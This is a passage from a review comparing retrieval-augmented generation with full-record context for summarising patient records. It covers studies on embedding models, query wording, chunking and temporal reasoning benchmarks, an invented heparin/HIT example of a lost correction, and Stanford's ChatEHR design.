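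| Text given to the model | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest notes, 3,000 tokens | 0.357 | 0.402 | 0.349 |
| 20 chunks | 0.503 | 0.567 | 0.581 |
| Latest notes, 8,000 tokens | 0.428 | 0.553 | 0.555 |
| 60 chunks | 0.518 | 0.586 | 0.611 |
| Latest notes, up to 64,000 tokens | 0.539 | 0.660 | 0.618 |
| Latest notes, up to 128,000 tokens | 0.507 | 0.611 | 0.623 |

With 8,000 tokens, retrieval still scored higher than the same amount of latest notes, but its lead had shrunk to between 0.03 and 0.09. Going from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered the average score by 0.032 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.049 for o4-mini, and raised it by a negligible 0.006 for DeepSeek-R1. The larger limit changed nothing for stays with records under 64,000 tokens, so where the average score fell, it fell further for the longer stays.

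Retrieval did best when only drug names were scored. All three models had a higher F1 for names with 60 retrieved chunks than with 128,000 tokens of notes (77.9 against 73.2 for DeepSeek-R1). Dates are harder because a treatment's start and end may be in different notes, and a model that receives only one of those notes has to guess the other date.

The researchers also examined why some drugs or dates were wrong. With 20 chunks, the search missed useful information for 32% of the medications on the specialists' lists. For 22.4%, the notes from the stay didn't contain enough information to work out the drug and its exact dates, most often because treatment had begun at another hospital before a transfer. No search method or context window can fix that unless the record includes the other hospital's documents.

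### Naming the key diagnoses

The third task called for the most judgement. The models had to name the diagnoses that needed active treatment or affected the patient's care, and leave out old or stable conditions. To make a reference list, the researchers had another language model, Google's Gemma 3, select the billing codes from each stay that the discharge summary suggested were important. Software then sorted the diagnoses in all the lists into about 530 broad categories and compared the lists. The table shows the F1 scores.

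| Text given to the model | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest notes, 3,000 tokens | 35.4 | 37.3 | 37.0 |
| 20 chunks | 34.8 | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| Latest notes, 8,000 tokens | 38.6 | 41.4 | 41.8 |
| 60 chunks | 38.1 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Latest notes, up to 64,000 tokens | 39.5 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| Latest notes, up to 128,000 tokens | 39.2 | 41.3 | 38.5 |

The choice of text made little difference, with each model's highest and lowest scores about five points apart across all settings. Retrieved passages often gave slightly worse results than the same amount of text from the latest notes, and every model did best with either 5,500 or 8,000 tokens of latest notes.

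A better list of diagnoses might not have scored much higher, because doctors differ over which diagnoses are important and converting them to categories adds errors. The researchers also suspect a ceiling of this kind. It would therefore be rash to conclude that 8,000 tokens of recent notes are enough for this task.

More text also helped when the model was scored against the complete list of billing codes, which includes minor and long-standing conditions. DeepSeek-R1 found 21% of the coded diagnoses with 3,000 tokens of the latest notes, 31% with 8,000 and 36% with 64,000. The notes and the model were the same as before, and only the definition of a complete list had changed. For a hospital that wants the patient's full medical history in the summary, this result is more relevant than the flat scores in the table.

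### Where the needed facts lie

The three results can be explained by where each kind of fact appears in the notes. A chest X-ray from the second day has its own report, and a doctor writing on the twelfth day has little reason to mention it again. There are also few types of scan, and they have standard names, so a short query can list them all. Retrieval is therefore close to ideal for finding scans, and the latest notes are a very poor source for them.

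Antibiotics fall between the other two tasks. The latest notes will probably mention a drug the patient is still taking, often with the day treatment began, but may omit one stopped last week. The latest notes work best for key diagnoses, because doctors keep a list of current problems in their daily notes and drop what no longer matters. A search for diagnoses finds chunks that mention any diagnosis, and cosine similarity cannot show which diagnoses changed the patient's care.

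Myers and colleagues tested only three tasks, each with its own query and scoring method, so a poor query could also explain the diagnosis result. Two other studies used different kinds of question on the same records, which makes their comparisons fairer.

*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on 100 simulated patient histories. The histories were conversations that an earlier project had generated from real hospital records, and they averaged about 30 admissions and 35,000 tokens. The models answered questions using either the latest 7,000 tokens or 7,000 tokens of retrieved chunks. On questions about one admission, such as why doctors withheld a drug, retrieval was on average 25 to 32 points more accurate, depending on the type of question. Its lead was only 7 to 13 points on questions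 that required comparing admissions, following a disease over time or counting events.

The second study, *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025), compared retrieval with the full record on 185 questions about patients' discharge summaries, sorted by type. Retrieval gave the better answer to 62% of the questions about a patient's condition or instructions, and the full record to 28%. For specific facts such as drugs and laboratory values, the two did equally well. For changes over time, the full record was better on 54% of the questions and retrieval on 37%. With only 41 such questions, the difference is seven questions and could be chance. Still, a difference in this direction would be expected, because a search that selects chunks one at a time can easily return the start of a trend without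 the end.

### The embedding model and the wording of the query

The choice of BGE came from an earlier experiment by much the same team. In *Lessons Learned on Information Retrieval in Electronic Health Records*, Myers, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared seven embedding models on searches for diagnoses, surgical procedures and antibiotics. They used notes from the University of Wisconsin hospital and MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records.

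They scored each search by average precision. For every relevant chunk, this takes the share of relevant chunks among those ranked at or above it, and then averages the shares:

AP = (1 / R) · Σ P(r)

R is the number of relevant chunks, the sum runs over the ranks r at which they appear, and P(r) is the share of the top r chunks that are relevant. If two chunks are relevant and they rank first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75. A random order scores roughly the share of all chunks that are relevant, which averaged 0.13 across the three Wisconsin sets and 0.23 across the MIMIC-III sets.

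BGE had the highest mean scores, 0.403 for Wisconsin and 0.475 for MIMIC-III. It was also the smallest model, with 335 million parameters. GatorTron-large, which has 8.9 billion parameters and was trained on a large collection of clinical notes, had the lowest mean scores, 0.191 and 0.270. On one of the six tests it did worse than a random order. Two of the other models had ranked above BGE on a public leaderboard for embeddings.

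GatorTron is a general model of clinical language, which does not by itself make it good at search. DR.EHR's developers trained their models specifically to match medical terms with the passages that refer to them, so the gains from that training need not conflict with these results.

*Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Mikkelsen, 2026) found much the same with different models and kinds of text. The medical language models BioBERT and ClinicalBERT did worse than general-purpose embedding models. They gave almost all documents similar embeddings, with an average cosine similarity above 0.90 between random pairs, which left little difference by which to rank the documents. The choice of embedding model accounted for 40.8% of the variation in search results, the type of document for 24.6%, and the format of the query for 19.2%. The models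 also ranked differently from one collection to another, so a hospital needs to test them on its own notes.

Changing the query takes almost no effort by comparison. In their 2024 experiment, Myers and colleagues searched with Llama-3-8B for "primary diagnosis" and got an average precision of 0.274. Searching for "patient's primary diagnosis" instead raised it to 0.367. That gain is about as large as the gap between BGE and the next best model on the Wisconsin notes. The three queries in the 2025 comparison may therefore have been far from the best. For example, "What antibiotics is the patient taking?" is in the present tense, but the task also covered drugs that the patient had stopped taking.

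A query can also assume something untrue, such as "Why did the patient stop taking lisinopril?" when the patient never took it. A fixed form can include such questions for every patient. Akinrele and colleagues tested 286 questions whose assumptions the history did not support. On average, their models handled these correctly 14.8% of the time with the full history and 28.7% with retrieved chunks. Small models are probably worse at this than large ones, but a system that searches field by field should at least have an option for "not in the record".

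### How many chunks, and how large

The right number of chunks also depends on the task. In the comparison by Myers and colleagues, going from 20 to 60 chunks raised F1 by 10 to 13 points for the scans and by 2 to 3 points for the diagnoses. It raised the Jaccard index for the antibiotics by no more than 0.03. When a patient has dozens of scans, each in a different chunk, a search that stops at 20 chunks will miss some. The scores for scans were still rising at 60, and the researchers suggest that more chunks might close the remaining gap to the full record.

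For antibiotics, the first 20 chunks contained most of what the search would find, but they lacked useful information for 32% of the medications. Lower-ranked chunks may mostly have repeated what was in the first ones. If so, a second search for when each drug was stopped would help more than retrieving more chunks.

Chunks of 128 tokens let a search draw on many different notes, but they can separate a finding from its explanation. AlMannaa and colleagues tried searching 512-token chunks but giving the model the whole note that each chunk came from. On questions that needed several discharge summaries, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 72.7 out of 100 for correctness with whole notes and at best 64.0 with chunks alone. A model with 32 billion parameters did slightly better with chunks. When the answer was in a single note, both models did better with chunks.

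In Mikkelsen's experiment, the method of cutting documents into chunks explained 0.2% of the variation. This is weak evidence about patient records, because the documents were only about 400 tokens long and a search counted as successful if it found any part of the right one. Finding the right document is only one step in summarising a record of several hundred notes.

### Old facts in long histories

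Myers and colleagues gave each model notes from only one hospital stay, which is a small part of most long records, so none of the models could have seen the telephone note about lisinopril. The models also had to produce lists, which are easier to score than a free summary but do not show whether a model can decide what belongs in a summary. Newer models have long since replaced the three they tested.

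*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on much longer records. It used the notes of 68 Stanford patients, who had a median of 400 notes each. A language model wrote questions that a doctor might have when admitting each patient, and physicians checked them, leaving 508. Nine models answered the questions, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4. Answers were scored on recall, the share of the facts in a reference answer that they included.

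The latest-notes method had a large advantage in this test because it could fill each model's context window, while retrieval supplied 50 chunks of up to 4,000 characters, or about 50,000 tokens in total. Retrieval still found as many facts or more with every model, using 69% fewer tokens on average. The gain was largest for cheap models, at 0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite but only 0.03 for GPT 5.4 Nano. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the best score, 0.78, with the latest notes, which means more than a fifth of the facts were still missing.

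For 63 questions, at least one necessary fact was last mentioned more than 180,000 tokens back, so copies in later notes could not have made up for the loss. On these questions, recall was 0.16 lower when the latest notes filled the window and 0.25 lower when they stopped at 180,000 tokens. Recall did not fall significantly with retrieval.

Some old facts were missed even though they were in the input. For one patient with a cough and breathlessness, Claude Opus 4.7 found a 2019 lung function test showing severe obstruction when it used retrieval. It missed the test when given the latest notes, although the test was in that text. Cahoon and colleagues blame duplicated text and unclear dates. However, recall was lower on questions that required facts from several encounters than on other questions, and retrieval did not narrow this gap, which was 0.13 with retrieval and 0.12 with the latest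 notes.

The latest-notes method loses old facts much sooner when the token budget is small. In the simulated histories that Akinrele and colleagues used, 7,000 tokens hold about six average admissions. The table shows how often the models answered correctly, depending on how many admissions back the evidence was. The last column gives results for the best retrieval method. For three of the models, that method combined chunks with short facts that another model had extracted beforehand.

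| Model | Latest history, 0–2 admissions back | Latest history, 21 or more back | Retrieval, 21 or more back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.8% | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 70.3% | 31.7% | 50.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 83.8% | 39.8% | 59.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.9% | 53.8% | 62.8% |

Models given the latest history correctly answered some questions about admissions it did not include, probably because later conversations repeated the facts or because the models guessed well. Retrieval also did worse on older evidence with three of the four models. As the evidence got older, accuracy fell faster with the latest history than with retrieved chunks by a statistically significant margin for only one model, Llama. The evidence that retrieval is more accurate on old facts is therefore stronger than the evidence that its accuracy falls less with age.

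### Retrieval against the full record over many years

Short histories and simple lists might also explain the near-tie between 60 chunks and 128,000 tokens. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) tested whether it holds for harder questions, using the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors treat for years with one drug combination after another. Oncologists in Munich answered 469 questions about 100 patients, and the researchers measured how often each system's answers matched theirs. All the systems used the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b.

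The full record scored 75.8%, effectively tied with the 75.4% of a RAG system that searched repeatedly and re-ranked its results. A single search, the method Myers and colleagues had used, scored 71.5%. Its score also fell the most as records got longer, dropping 26.5 points between the patients with the least text and those with the most, compared with 19.6 points for the full record. Only ten patients were in the longest group. When the researchers repeated the test on 89 questions about patients at an American hospital, the single search scored 79.2% and the full record 74.1%, with wide margins of error. An AI agent that planned its own searches did better than all of these methods at both hospitals.

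For *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) turned 385 hospital records into conversations and asked four models 6,271 questions about them. Every model did best with the full text, scoring one to four points higher than with retrieval. With only the last visit, the models scored far lower than with either, by about 14 to 29 points depending on the model. Retrieval here meant choosing five complete visits, which may have been most of the record for some patients, and choosing ten brought no consistent gain. The gap between retrieval and the full text is small enough that the result comes closer to confirming the near-tie than refuting it. Retrieval is still much cheaper. For the Stanford questions, Cahoon and colleagues estimate that it would cut the cost of using Claude Opus 4.7 by 86%.

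A tie between the two methods can also mean that both are far from good. In *ObGynLongBench*, Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how much a perfect search could improve on reading the full history. They wrote 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in real pregnancies and gave 17 models either the full history up to the decision, about 31,000 tokens on average, or only the facts needed for the answer. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, answered 79.1% correctly with the needed facts and 68.7% with the full history. The other models scored between 8 and 23 points lower with the full history than with the needed facts.

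Most models did only slightly worse with records from the day of the decision alone than with the full history, and three did better. The older notes contained facts that could have raised the scores considerably, but the models made little use of them. Part of this difference in scores is unfair to any real system, because whoever selects exactly the right facts has already done some of the doctor's thinking. Even so, all these histories would fit several times over in a current context window, and on this evidence a larger window would not have helped.

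## Multi-day hospital stays: the order of events and reasoning in several steps

A summary of a long hospital stay has to connect events as well as list them. *Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction* (Kruse, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose abnormal blood pressure and high white cell count led to a CT scan. The scan showed a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, and doctors then put the patient on a ventilator. Kruse and colleagues call following such links from event to action "temporal reasoning", and they tested five open-weight models on tasks that should require it.

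### Three tasks and three methods

The first two tasks used intensive care stays of more than 72 hours from MIMIC-III. The researchers turned vital signs, laboratory results and drug doses into short sentences, such as "Lactate is 2.40 mmol/L", and put them in chronological order. Where possible, they kept only abnormal laboratory results and vital signs.

In the first task, the models wrote the diagnosis, hospital course and instructions for a discharge summary. In the second, they wrote a doctor's daily assessment and plan, the part of a progress note that lists the patient's current problems and how to treat them. In the third, they used structured data from Stanford patients to predict whether a patient would receive a particular diagnosis within a year.

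For the daily plan, each model received one of three inputs:

- the day's measurements and treatments
- the same data plus yesterday's progress note
- the same data plus every earlier progress note from the stay

The researchers withheld the day's note, used its assessment and plan as the reference answer, and compared three methods. In direct generation, the model read the whole input and wrote the text. In RAG, the model received chunks chosen with BGE, the embedding model that had done best in the 2024 experiment by Myers and colleagues. In the third method, the model first listed the important events, then wrote from both the input and the list.

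### Daily plans with and without earlier notes

The table shows ROUGE-L scores out of 100 for the three models that wrote daily plans with both direct generation and RAG.

| Model and method | No earlier note | Yesterday's note | All earlier notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B, direct | 16.6 | 33.2 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3-8B, RAG | 15.5 | 22.1 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-7B, direct | 17.7 | 26.1 | 23.3 |
| Mistral-7B, RAG | 17.2 | 29.5 | 27.4 |
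| Qwen2.5-7B, direct | 15.2 | 20.7 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAG | 15.6 | 25.4 | 25.4 |

Adding the previous day's note doubled Llama 3's score with direct generation. Adding the rest of the earlier notes raised only Qwen's direct-generation score, by 0.9 points. Retrieval helped Mistral and Qwen when they had earlier notes to search, but it cut Llama 3's score by a third.

Context windows may explain some of these results. The input averaged 5,375 tokens with one earlier note and 6,875 with all of them, and reached nearly 10,000 by the fourth day. Kruse and colleagues give Mistral's limit as 4,000 tokens, so the average input was too long for it even with one note. Retrieval may have helped Mistral simply by shortening the text. Window size cannot explain Qwen's gain, since its window held 128,000 tokens, or Llama 3's loss, since the average input fit in its 8,000-token window.

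Adding older notes did not improve performance, which Kruse and colleagues interpret as a sign that models struggle with longer patient histories. For Llama 3 and Mistral, their small context windows are an equally good explanation. Even the longest input was about a tenth the length of the median Wisconsin chart from 2022, so these results are weak evidence of how well models summarise a full record.

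### What the scores reward

Doctors often copy yesterday's plan into today's note, so a model that repeats the old plan can score well on ROUGE-L even if it misses the one line that changed. This makes it hard to tell reasoning from copying in the daily plans.

In another experiment, Kruse and colleagues replaced the doctors' earlier notes with notes the model had written. With one earlier note, Llama 3's score fell from 33.2 to 28.9. Mistral's fell from 26.1 to 17.6, about the same as with no earlier note. The researchers suggest that models reading their own notes may build up errors over several days. Losing the doctor's wording would also lower the scores, and ROUGE scores don't show how much of the drop is due to each cause.

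They also used BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens and so gives some credit for synonyms. However, the score can barely change even when accuracy differs greatly. When Akinrele and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the latest part of a patient's history, its BERTScore was 0.86 and a judge model marked 31.6% of its answers correct. With retrieved chunks and extracted facts, its BERTScore was 0.87 and the judge marked 52.6% correct.

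The most informative scores for Qwen's daily plans came from a language model that rated them on a scale validated with clinicians. RAG raised the average rating for accuracy from 3.2 to 4.0 out of 5, and for thoroughness from 2.7 to 3.5. The rating for synthesis, the closest of the measures to reasoning, fell from 3.8 to 3.6. Retrieval seems to have helped Qwen include more of the right facts, but there is no sign that it helped Qwen connect them.

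### Short inputs in the other two tasks

For the discharge summaries, the models received only the last 24 or 48 hours of the stay, to avoid overloading them. These inputs averaged 500 and 1,940 tokens respectively. A hospital course should cover the whole stay, but a model could not describe an operation on the second day of a long stay unless a note from those final hours mentioned it. The judge model gave Qwen's discharge summaries about 1.4 out of 5 for thoroughness with direct generation and 1.5 with RAG.

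RAG raised ROUGE-L for three of the four models tested with it, with the largest gain for Llama 3 (from 11.8 to 15.9), but lowered Mistral's score from 16.3 to 15.0. These differences are weak evidence of how well RAG finds facts, because the search had so little text to leave out. The tested setting that covered the least text retrieved 20 chunks of 250 units with an overlap of 100. Even if those units were characters and not tokens, the chunks could cover 3,100 characters, or about 775 tokens. That is more than the average 24-hour input, so the search would often have returned the whole input in a different order.

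The researchers also shuffled the measurements to see whether their order mattered. The models did slightly better with the shuffled data than with the ordered data. Kruse and colleagues suggest that patients' conditions change little just before discharge. The order of events could still matter a great deal over a whole stay, which this experiment did not cover.

In the third task, the models forecast diagnoses instead of summarising records, and the inputs averaged 1,989 tokens. They mostly predicted that patients would not get the disease. For coeliac disease, Qwen was right about 96.05% of patients but correctly identified none of those who would be diagnosed. Answering "no" every time would have scored 96.54%. With RAG, Mistral's accuracy rose and its F1 fell for all six diseases, as would happen if it answered "no" more often.

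### Listing events before summarising

Doctors often make a timeline before they write up a complicated case, so it is reasonable to ask a model to do the same. For daily plans, Kruse and colleagues prompted the model to list changes in symptoms, critical test results, treatments, decisions by the care team and new diagnoses, with a time and a reason for each. For example, the model listed a blood pressure of 88/46 and explained that the patient might need more fluid or a change in medication.

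Lists of events did not improve the summaries. Llama 3's best ROUGE-L score for daily plans was 31.6 with a list and 33.2 without one. Mistral and Qwen also scored higher without a list, and their best scores came from RAG. Lists did not help even when the model included events from the following day, which a doctor writing the plan could not have known. For discharge summaries, Mistral's score for the hospital course fell from 12.3 to 10.0 with a list.

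A small model may choose the wrong events, and the list then draws attention to them. Adding the list to the original input also made the prompts longer. These results do not rule out a benefit for larger models or for records too long to read in one go.

A list that replaces the original text may keep the facts but lose the connections between them. Wang and colleagues planted sentences in patient histories stating that a physician considered a finding consistent with a particular diagnosis. A model then compressed each history into a 500-token summary or into entries for one of two memory systems. The laboratory result usually survived, but models answering from the summaries recovered none of the 19 planted connections, and models using the memory systems recovered at most one. With so few cases the exact rate is uncertain, but a timeline meant to replace the notes should have a place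 for why each event happened.

### Diagnoses that should have been dropped

Kruse and colleagues have the least evidence on what matters most for patients. One senior emergency physician reviewed 10 pairs of discharge summaries by Qwen, each with one summary written using RAG and one written directly. The RAG summaries had slightly fewer hallucinations and were somewhat more relevant. Both methods kept outdated or disproven diagnoses, but the researchers don't report how often this happened.

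They regard these errors as failures of temporal reasoning. That is plausible, because a model has to work out which of two conflicting notes is current. However, the models received only the notes from the end of each stay. If a doctor ruled out pneumonia on the third day and a copied note on the ninth still mentioned it, the input may have contained the diagnosis without the correction, in which case better reasoning could not have fixed the summary.

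Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, ran a similar test on a larger scale. They took 300 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III and had a model add an unsupported diagnosis to a note as an open possibility. Another model, Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, then read the record and summarised the hospital course. The planted diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of Gemma's summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%.

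The summaries almost always called the planted diagnosis possible, as the altered note had. Nothing later in the record disproved it, so repeating it was not clearly a mistake by the model, but it could still cause harm. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and considered 14 of the planted diagnoses unsupported. Seven of the 14 appeared in the summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Standard quality scores barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would miss the problem.

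Summaries can also become part of the record that the next model reads. Liu and colleagues added AI-written summaries of earlier notes until they made up half the text. A judge model then rated the accuracy of new summaries about 0.4 to 0.5 points lower on a five-point scale than when the added text was copied from human notes or standard filler. The effect was about half the normal variation between two attempts at the same summary, but ROUGE-L scores fell for all seven models tested.

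### A chain of four notes

An invented case shows how retrieval can bring back a diagnosis that doctors have already rejected. A patient receives heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Heparin can cause an immune reaction called heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT), in which the platelet count falls and dangerous clots form. Someone who has had HIT should generally avoid heparin, which hospitals use routinely, including in heart surgery. The patient's record contains four linked notes.

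1. Day 2: "Clot in left leg. Started heparin."
2. Day 8: "Platelets 84, were 210. Probable HIT."
3. Day 8, evening: "Stopped heparin, switched to argatroban."
4. Day 12: "SRA negative. Not HIT, platelets fell due to sepsis. Heparin OK in future."

Argatroban is an alternative to heparin, and the SRA is a blood test used to confirm HIT. If the search finds all four notes, the model can write that doctors suspected HIT and ruled it out. If it finds only the first three, the model may write: "On day 8 the patient developed probable HIT on heparin. Doctors switched to argatroban. Avoid heparin."

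That summary reads well and fits everything the model received, but it has been out of date since day 12. At the patient's next operation, it could lead a surgical team to avoid the standard drug unnecessarily. Losing the fourth note is harder to spot than losing the second, because the summary still seems complete without it. If the second were lost, a reader would wonder why the doctors stopped heparin.

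If the search finds each note independently with probability p, it finds all four notes with probability p⁴ and only the first three with probability p³(1 − p).

| Chance of finding each note | All four notes | First three without the last |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 10% |
| 90% | 66% | 7% |
| 95% | 81% | 4% |
| 99% | 96% | 1% |

A search that finds 80% of relevant notes would return the whole chain of four less than half the time. To return all four 95% of the time, it would have to find each one about 98.7% of the time.

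Copying makes some errors less likely and others more likely. Suppose each of the first three facts appears in three notes, while the correction appears in only one. If the search finds any given note 80% of the time, it finds at least one copy of an earlier fact with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The copies raise the chance of finding the whole chain from 41% to 78%, but they also raise the chance of finding everything except the correction from 10% to 20%. This calculation leaves out the copies' effect on the ranking.

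The notes and probabilities are illustrative. In a real search, the results for related notes are not independent. All four notes might rank highly because they concern the same problem, and the whole chain would then be easier to find than the table suggests. Or the last note might rank low because "SRA negative" doesn't look much like "adverse drug reactions". Neither Kruse and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured how often a search returns a diagnosis without its correction. The closest real example is the antibiotics task from Myers and colleagues, where a search could find the start of a treatment and miss the end.

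Sahoo, Bharti and Sasidharan (2026), in *Temporal Evidence Allocation For Longitudinal Clinical Retrieval*, call this the missing transition problem. Cancer records restate the main diagnosis in report after report, while a recurrence or a change of treatment may appear only once. The researchers' opening example is also invented, but they tested retrieval on the records of 20 cancer patients.

The models had to find the dates of up to 11 milestones, such as the start of each treatment. They filled in 38.8% of the dates when each query searched the whole record at once, and 53.8% when it searched each three-month period separately. The second method retrieved about ten times as much evidence, so the gain may not have come from spreading the search over time. There were also no expert-prepared timelines to check the dates against, so a date could count as filled in and still be wrong.

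A simpler change was to tell the model which milestones normally come before others, for example that a treatment must start before it ends. Without these rules, the average rate of pairs in the wrong order rose from 1% to 8%, although the model had the same evidence. Such rules can catch an impossible sequence, but they would not catch the outdated heparin summary, because its events are in the right order.

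*Generated Context versus Governed State* (2026) argues that such errors have a more basic cause: many systems treat the record as if it were the patient's actual condition. When asked whether a patient is taking a blood thinner, such a system answers from whichever fragment the search returns. The paper proposes separating the time when something was true from the time when the system received the information. In the heparin case, the note from day 12 changes what doctors should believe about day 8. Sorting notes by date would show which came last, but the system would still have to recognise that the last note cancels an earlier diagnosis.

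A system could also run a second search for each diagnosis it finds, to check whether anyone later ruled it out. This is one argument for letting an AI agent search repeatedly. In *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), agents that gathered their own evidence were better at diagnosis than a model given the relevant chart in a single prompt, but were generally no better at other tasks.

### Tests across several admissions

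Direct tests of reasoning over time are still uncommon. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found that discussions of clinical reasoning often mention reasoning over time, but scoring tools rarely measure it. Some tests also favour recent events. In MedAlign, an earlier set of instructions written by clinicians, 55.3% concern the last quarter of the patient's timeline. A system that ignored the first half of every record could still do well on many of the instructions.

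*MedLoCoMo* (2026), which introduced the simulated histories that Akinrele and colleagues used, compares questions about one admission with questions that need evidence from several. GPT-5.1 answered 88.4% of the single-admission questions correctly and 39.9% of the multi-admission questions. All 13 models in the main comparison did worse on the multi-admission questions. The histories averaged about 74,500 tokens by the developers' count (Akinrele and colleagues' figure of 35,000 was an estimate). All of them fitted in GPT-5.1's context window, so truncation cannot explain its lower score on the multi-admission questions.

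Retrieval improved accuracy more on the easier questions. With keyword search, the accuracy of Gemma 3-12B rose from 43.8% to 53.2% on questions about one admission, but only from 22.7% to 27.0% on questions about several. The scoring may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of question, since a comparison of several admissions can have more than one reasonable answer and the reference answers were limited to ten words.

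The questions in ClinTraceBench, by Wang and colleagues, have more definite answers. One type asks whether a laboratory value rose, fell or stayed stable over two to five visits, and by how much. With the full text, the four models got between 26% and 47% of these right. GPT-4o-mini scored 26%, below the 33% it got with no patient history. On multiple-choice questions about a single documented treatment, the models scored between 87% and 97%.

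Retrieval found a relevant visit among its first five results for 92.6% of the questions it could help with. One visit is enough to answer a question about a single treatment, but a question about a trend requires several values. The low scores with the full text show that the models often failed to compare those values even when they had them all. Both tests used conversations generated by language models, which may contain less repetition and contradiction than real notes, so results for real records could be worse.

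### When the correction arrives

Even if a search finds all the relevant records, the model must still use them to correct a wrong diagnosis. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) tracked a model's working diagnosis in 181 cases as it gathered evidence in steps. Of the 630 steps that began with a wrong diagnosis, 572 ended with one. The diagnosis stayed wrong in every step that added no new fact, and in 272 of the 330 steps (82%) that did add one.

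Some of those facts may not have settled the diagnosis, so the model did not necessarily miss clear evidence each time. The negative test in the heparin case is much more decisive, and the note explicitly rules out HIT. A hospital could test its own system by putting a similar note, including the correction, in the prompt and checking whether the summary drops the diagnosis. If the summary still reports HIT, retrieving more notes will not solve the problem.

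## Stanford's ChatEHR: the whole record in the context window

One way to avoid retrieving a diagnosis without its correction is to give the model the patient's whole record instead of searching it. Stanford Health Care built its chat assistant, ChatEHR, this way. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works, how clinicians use it and how often its summaries contain errors.

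### Why the builders wanted the full record

Stanford's first tool of this kind, SecureGPT, opened in January 2024 and let staff use several language models with patient data. Staff had to copy text from the record and paste it into a separate web page, which discouraged them from using the tool for long histories. Shah and colleagues concluded that the model needed live access to the patient's full record in its context window and the tool had to be inside the record software.

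The clinical argument is that doctors often don't know in advance which part of a patient's history will matter. In Stanford University's *AI lets clinicians ‘chat’ with medical records*, the hospital physician Jonathan Chen gives the example of a patient who comes to the emergency room with chest pain. The admitting doctor needs to know about earlier drugs, their side effects and past operations. Patients transferred from other hospitals may arrive with hundreds of pages of records.

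Shah and colleagues also report a case from the pilot in which a user could establish only that a lymph node biopsy contained cancer of an uncertain type, even after almost 70 stains. ChatEHR found another hospital's diagnosis of a form of squamous cell carcinoma, and specialists in skin pathology then reached a definite diagnosis. A search for earlier cancer diagnoses might have found the same document, so the case is better evidence for including other hospitals' records than for sending the model the patient's whole record.

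Early versions of ChatEHR used "various retrieval methods", according to *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), which ChatEHR's builders wrote for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). They say they needed another approach to keep answers accurate and fast, but give no results for the methods they abandoned.

### From the patient's record to an answer

ChatEHR answers a question in five steps.

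1. The clinician opens a tab in the patient's record and selects a time range and the types of data to include, such as notes, laboratory results, medication orders and records from other organisations.
2. The software fetches the data live, mostly in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data.
3. It counts the tokens and chooses a language model accordingly.
4. If the record exceeds that model's context window, the software splits it into parts and sends them to the model in parallel.
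5. It assembles the partial answers into one response.

Standing instructions tell the model to use only facts in the supplied data and, if the answer isn't there, to explain that it may lie outside the selected period. Without that explanation, a doctor who selected the past two years could take "no drug reactions found" to cover the patient's whole life and miss the nine-year-old lisinopril reaction.

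The user therefore decides how much of the record the model receives. Only a third of sessions used every available type of data, although more than half included records from other organisations. Leaving out a type makes sense for a narrow question, such as one about the latest cholesterol test. In a summary of the patient's history, it omits part of the record, as a token limit can, except that the user chooses what to leave out. Shah and colleagues don't report which time ranges users chose.

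### What splitting a record can lose

The largest records at Stanford contain 20 million tokens. A model with a one-million-token window would have to read such a record in slightly more than 20 parts, because the instructions and answers also use some of the window.

Splitting has an advantage over retrieving the top k chunks because a model reads every passage at least once, so the telephone note about lisinopril cannot be excluded for ranking 61st. Splitting may lose very little for a question such as "Which drugs has this patient reacted to?", because the model lists the drugs in each part and the software joins the lists.

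Questions about how events relate to each other are harder. In the invented heparin case, doctors suspected HIT on day 8 and ruled it out on day 12. If the record is split between those two days, the model given the first part reports probable HIT. The model given the second part gets a negative test and a note that heparin is safe, but not the earlier warning, so it may leave the test out as a minor detail. The step that merges the two answers would then receive only the outdated diagnosis.

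Stanford HAI describes dividing the record by type of data, with separate calls to the model for medications, laboratory results or procedures. This keeps a long series of blood tests together, which should help with trends, but it could also separate a cause from its effect. One call would include the fall in the patient's platelets from 210 to 84 but no drugs, while another would include the switch from heparin to argatroban but not the reason for it.

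Merging also compresses the record severely. If 20 parts of a 20-million-token record each produce a 500-token answer, the merging step works from 10,000 tokens, or one two-thousandth of the record. It cannot reread the notes to settle a contradiction unless the system allows it. Errors can also accumulate across the parts. If each part had a 2% chance of producing an invented allergy, 20 parts would have a 33% chance of producing at least one.

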